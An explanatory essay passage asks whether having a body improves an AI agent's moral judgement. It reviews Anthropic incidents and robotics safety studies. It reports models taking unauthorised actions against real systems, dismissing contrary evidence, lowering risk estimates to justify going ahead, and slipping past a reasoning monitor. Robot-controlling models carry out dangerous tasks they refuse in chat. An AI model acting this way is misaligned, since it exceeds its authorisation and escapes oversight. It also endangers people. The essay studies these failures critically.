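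The objector's diagnosis fits Opus 4.7 worst, because the model recognised that the company was real. It was wrong about whether it had permission, and an agent can make that mistake even when it knows where it is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

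Someone who favours the faulty-sensor reply can point out that the instructions in Anthropic's tests were false. If the developers had sealed off the tests as they intended, the models would have harmed nobody. Information also made some difference. Mythos 5 mostly stood down when told plainly in a message that it was on the real internet, and Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised it.

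But better information can't be the whole remedy when an agent disregards much of what it already has. Mythos 5 behaved like a dispatcher who sends a boat to the school, then finds reasons to dismiss three messages that people are still in the clinic because the boat has already left. Anthropic calls these two faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and people have both despite having bodies.

The recklessness is clearest where the model gave a number. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2% without any new evidence about the target. Suppose an action would do harm *H* if the target is real, the chance of that is *p*, and finishing the exercise is worth *V*. On a simple weighing of harm against benefit, the action is justified only if *p* × *H* is less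 than *V*. At 5%, the harm must be less than 20 times the value of finishing, and at 1%, less than 100 times. Breaking into a stranger's systems is plausibly worse than that when the agent gains only the answer to an exercise, so the model had a reason to stop and ask even though it was unsure whether the target was real.

Having been hurt may make people hesitate, and Véliz might say it would have made the agent hesitate too, but training seems able to make a model more careful without giving it a body or feelings. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

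Other checks don't depend on the agent's own judgement. The shopkeeper couldn't spend money without a person's approval, however good its reasons sounded. Such checks work best when they don't rely on the agent's account of events. A monitoring system that Anthropic tried out, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

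Relief services hold drills, so the flood program could also be unsure whether an emergency is real. Treating a drill as a flood wastes some fuel, but treating a flood as a drill may leave two patients without oxygen. The cautious choice is therefore to send the boat, whereas in the security tests it was to stop in case the organisations were real. In both cases, an agent that can't tell whether the people are real risks less harm by acting as if they are, and it doesn't need a body to do that.

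## What changes when a language model controls a robot

If a body supplies something that software agents lack, a language model should assess situations better when it has a body. Researchers can now test this, because the same model that answers questions in a chat window can also control a robot.

### A fair test

A fair test would present the same situations to one model in three ways. In the text version, the model reads that two patients at the clinic depend on oxygen and that water has reached the window sills. In the image version, it receives photographs of the same patients and water. In the robot version, it controls a robot at the scene and receives video from the robot's camera. Each time, the researchers would ask the model what should happen and why, then compare its answers across the three versions and with people's answers.

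It is hard to give a model the same information in text and in an image. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, notes that a comparison between the two has to control for their meaning and for how much they tell the model about the task. A sentence that mentions oxygen cylinders signals that they are important, whereas a model shown a photograph has to notice them itself. A picture can also change the right answer. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable actions were in pictured situations, and the picture could make the same written action seem better or worse. A model that changes its verdict between text and image has therefore made a mistake only if the relevant facts are the same in both.

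The choice of robot matters too, since a pair of arms and a wheeled base allow different actions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends keeping the model fixed, matching the scenes and reporting the results for each body separately. The test also needs harmless versions of every situation, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look safe. Researchers should record the verdict separately from the action, because a robot that drops the knife before hurting anyone hasn't shown good judgement.

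No published study appears to have compared a model's moral verdicts across text, images and a robot in this way. Some studies compare verdicts without a robot, and others use a robot but record only what the model does or refuses to do.

### Moral verdicts without a robot

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) used only text to test models that might control robots. In one task, the model completed a sentence in which a rescue robot assigned someone a low, medium or high priority. The prompt described the person only by a characteristic such as nationality or disability. GPT-3.5 gave low priority to white and able-bodied people, among others. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, did the same but also gave low priority to Kenyans and Buddhists. The prompts contained no information about who was in danger, so neither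 model had a good basis for its ranking.

Azeem and colleagues also asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot. The number of harmful tasks they accepted ranged from one for Microsoft's Copilot to ten for HuggingChat. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. These results provide a baseline for the models' judgement without a robot body. If a robot run by one of these models took someone's wheelchair, the robot's body would not explain the model's bad judgement.

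Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark uses both text and pictures to test whether models can tell if an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judges 83.6% of the time overall, and about 90% of the time on text scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports. A model could answer many of the picture questions without looking at the picture, so the researchers wrote some that required it, such as questions about the instruction "place finger under this," where the danger depends on the object shown.

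Sermanet and colleagues also had the model judge live scenes, over a video call rather than through a robot. It judged cutting a banana with a knife acceptable and cutting a hand unacceptable. In another trial it judged cutting the banana unacceptable on the grounds that the banana was fragile. The model had identified the banana correctly, so the error was in its judgement.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested models on a later version of the benchmark, and they tended to score lower on images, video and actions than on text. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for regulating robots, no model in that evaluation reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body. Google DeepMind has since used a newer version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in evaluating Gemini Robotics 2, which it released in July 2026.

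In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most closely matches the first two parts of the fair test. They gave six models the same moral dilemmas as text and as video-game-style pictures with the description written inside the picture. In a third version, the model first described the picture in words and then decided from its own description. This separated the effect of extra detail from the effect of looking at an image.

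Some of the dilemmas asked whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with ratios from ten deaths for each life saved to ten lives saved for each death. When the dilemmas were presented as text, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio improved. With pictures, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. Answers based on the model's own descriptions of the pictures mostly resembled the text answers, so extra detail wasn't the main cause of the difference. Poor visual perception wasn't the main cause either, because every model could copy the writing in the pictures almost perfectly.

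This suggests that a camera does not always improve an agent's assessment. A relief program with this weakness might weigh forty people against nine sensibly when reading a report, then ignore the numbers when shown photographs of the two shelters. But the effect was much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a large Qwen model was more consistent than a small one, so better training may remove it. The experiment also used cartoon scenes, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

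### The same models in chat and at a robot's controls

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models five dangerous tasks, changing only how the model received the task and responded to it. The tasks were to stab a baby doll, put a can of compressed air on a burner, put a screwdriver into a toaster, put a lithium battery into water, and pour bleach and ammonia into the same cup. The researchers used a two-armed robot and built a matching simulation.

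| What the model had to do | Share of trials in which it refused |
|---|---|
| Give a user written instructions | 73% |
| Write a plan, having read that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write code for the simulated robot, without images | 25% |
| Move the simulated grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the grippers, using images and a list of the objects | 18% |
| Set the simulated joint angles, using camera images | 19% |

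Six of the models also controlled the physical robot. They refused 18% of 612 trials in which they moved the grippers, almost the same rate as in the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text but refused none of its trials on the real robot.

Most of the fall in refusals appears in the row for writing code, where the model had no camera images. The list of objects also made no difference. With it, the models refused the battery task in 68 of 70 written plans but in none of the robot trials, so they weren't complying merely because they couldn't identify the objects. The important change seems to be from describing an action to issuing commands, which software agents also do. In earlier experiments that support this reading, models refused harmful requests in conversation and then carried them out through software tools.

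The study has some weaknesses. It used one wording for each task, and another language model classified the simulated trials. It is also debatable whether stabbing a doll is wrong.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) offers a more gradual comparison across eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks. In each task, the instruction is harmless in itself, but the scene makes it dangerous to follow. For example, someone asks the robot to refrigerate whatever needs to stay cold, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for laboratory chemicals. Alt presented each task in six ways, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and included the information that revealed the danger in all six. If the model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead.

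The average rate of unsafe actions across six models rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The whole rise came from the three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable change.

Alt also measured each step separately. Telling the model that it was the robot, instead of asking it to advise one, had no measurable effect. Replacing the written scene with an image added 11 percentage points, asking for a plan made of robot commands added 8, having the model act one step at a time added 7, and connecting it to the simulated arm added 9. Only the effect of switching from text to image was large enough to rule out chance, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm the arm caused.

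Even this careful design didn't make the versions fully equivalent. In one task, the robot had to light a candle a few centimetres below a curtain. Models did so in 57 of 60 trials when they answered from an image, but in only 14 of 60 when they acted step by step from written reports. Alt notes that some dangers, such as the curtain just above the candle, are easier to notice in one form than another.

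The two studies disagree about closed models. Every closed model that Sun and colleagues tested refused less when it controlled a robot, including GPT-6 Astra, one of the closed models that Alt found no less safe. The studies used different tasks, and Sun and colleagues counted refusals, while Alt counted dangerous actions that the model completed. It is therefore too early to conclude that controlling a robot makes every model less safe, but neither study suggests that it makes models generally safer.

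### Perceiving, acting and judging

A robot can do harm because it doesn't recognise an object, because its arm slips, or because the model controlling it doesn't identify the action as wrong. The transcripts from the physical robot help distinguish these causes.

The models usually perceived objects less accurately in images than in text, where the researchers had named them. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and both it and GPT-5.6 Sol described it as things like a bag of pink food. A robot should be able to make up for this by moving and looking again, provided the model reconsiders what it sees, but the models rarely did so. Only 12 of 214 refusals on safety grounds came after the robot had started the task, usually when a camera on its wrist showed the object up close. In 11 of those 12 cases, the first image already contained the clue.

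A robot most obviously gives a model the ability to act, though models still use it clumsily. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), Andon Labs gave six models control of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray. The models had to find a delivery, work out which bag contained butter and take the butter to someone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the trials on average, while people completed 95%.

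Three human operators steered the same robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building. Their advantage must have come from what they already knew or how they reasoned, since they weren't using their own bodies to do the tasks. In one task, the person who had asked for the butter had left their desk. Every model failed to notice this and ask where they had gone, while the human operators always did. This fits the objector's point about the dispatcher who has lived in the human world, but it also shows that a person can use that experience through a screen. Each model attempted each task only five times, so the exact scores are less reliable than the size of the gap.

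Newer models control robots much better, but this added skill has not reliably made them more careful about what they do with a robot. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on tests of robot control. The same paper reports how six models responded to four of the dangerous instructions from *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*. On three of them, no model refused more than 5% of the time.

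Models made unsafe decisions even when they had identified the objects correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to mix them, which would produce a poisonous gas. Sun and colleagues think it failed to work out the consequences. In three other trials, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the doll and still stabbed it, which it had refused to do in every text trial. Alt found that models had pointed out the danger before acting in 73% of unsafe trials. They also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

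However, when GPT-6 Astra set the joint angles of the physical robot, it refused half of the toaster trials because it couldn't check that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No model controlling the simulated arms by camera raised this concern. Working with a real toaster may have made the model more careful, but this one example doesn't show a general effect.

None of these robot experiments elicited a moral judgment from the model as it acted. A model that pours the bleach may have judged the action acceptable, or judged it wrong and done it anyway. The experiments show that a model can behave worse when it controls a robot, but its moral beliefs may not have changed.

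### Adding a body and learning through one

An objector can reply that attaching a robot to a model trained on text is not the kind of embodiment they meant, because the model did not grow up in that body or learn anything through it. On this view, one should expect poor results from language models with robot arms. An objector can defend Cruz's prediction that machines in our circumstances would come to share our values in the same way.

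This answer is reasonable. The experiments show that adding a body to a trained model is not enough to improve its judgement, but they don't test what the model would be like if it had learned through a body. In *Butter-Bench*, for example, some models tried to drive the wheeled robot down a flight of stairs. They began to avoid stairs when the researchers told them that the robot had wheels, but Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could list every such limit for a more complex machine. A robot that had learned to move by trial and error might not need such a list.

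Some models have had extra training for work with robots, with mixed results. Google tuned Gemini ER 1.5 for reasoning about the physical world, yet it scored 27% on *Butter-Bench*, below the 40% of the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google hasn't specified which Gemini model it tuned, and it may have been smaller than 2.5 Pro, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), training on 40,000 selected examples improved the safety decisions of two small models. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) reports that models in the second ASIMOV study got much better at staying within physical limits after training on written reasoning about those limits.

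In both cases, people chose the lessons, and no robot had to break anything to learn them. The results are evidence that a model can get better at judging physical danger without experience in a body of its own, but they don't show that such training can replace everything a model might learn from having a body.

Some robots learn from the start through their own experience. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues reported that a four-legged robot had learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of practice, without a simulator or earlier training. In 2025, Prasanna Vijayaraghavan, Jun Tani and colleagues described a robot arm that learned short commands together with the matching movements and sights. With enough variety in its training, it could carry out combinations of verb and object that it hadn't practised. This is a small example of words acquiring meaning through a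 body, much as the objector recommends. But these robots learned to walk and to move blocks, abilities far too limited for anyone to test their moral judgement.

To test the objector's claim, researchers would need two models with equally good command of language, one of which had learned partly through a robot. They could then give both the same written reports from the flood. If the model with robot experience was better only at judging whether a volunteer could carry a patient down wet stairs, that would fit the word-rating studies, where models differed most from people on words about movement. If it was also better at explaining why the old woman felt humiliated, the objector would have much stronger evidence that a body contributes to moral understanding.

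Such a robot still couldn't learn everything firsthand. Nobody would let it learn what drowning is by failing to rescue people, so it would have to rely on what others told it, as most people do. Once the model had learned what it could from controlling the robot, engineers could also easily copy it onto the relief service's computers and run it without the robot. The objector would then have to decide whether the copy, a software agent with no body, was still an ethical agent.
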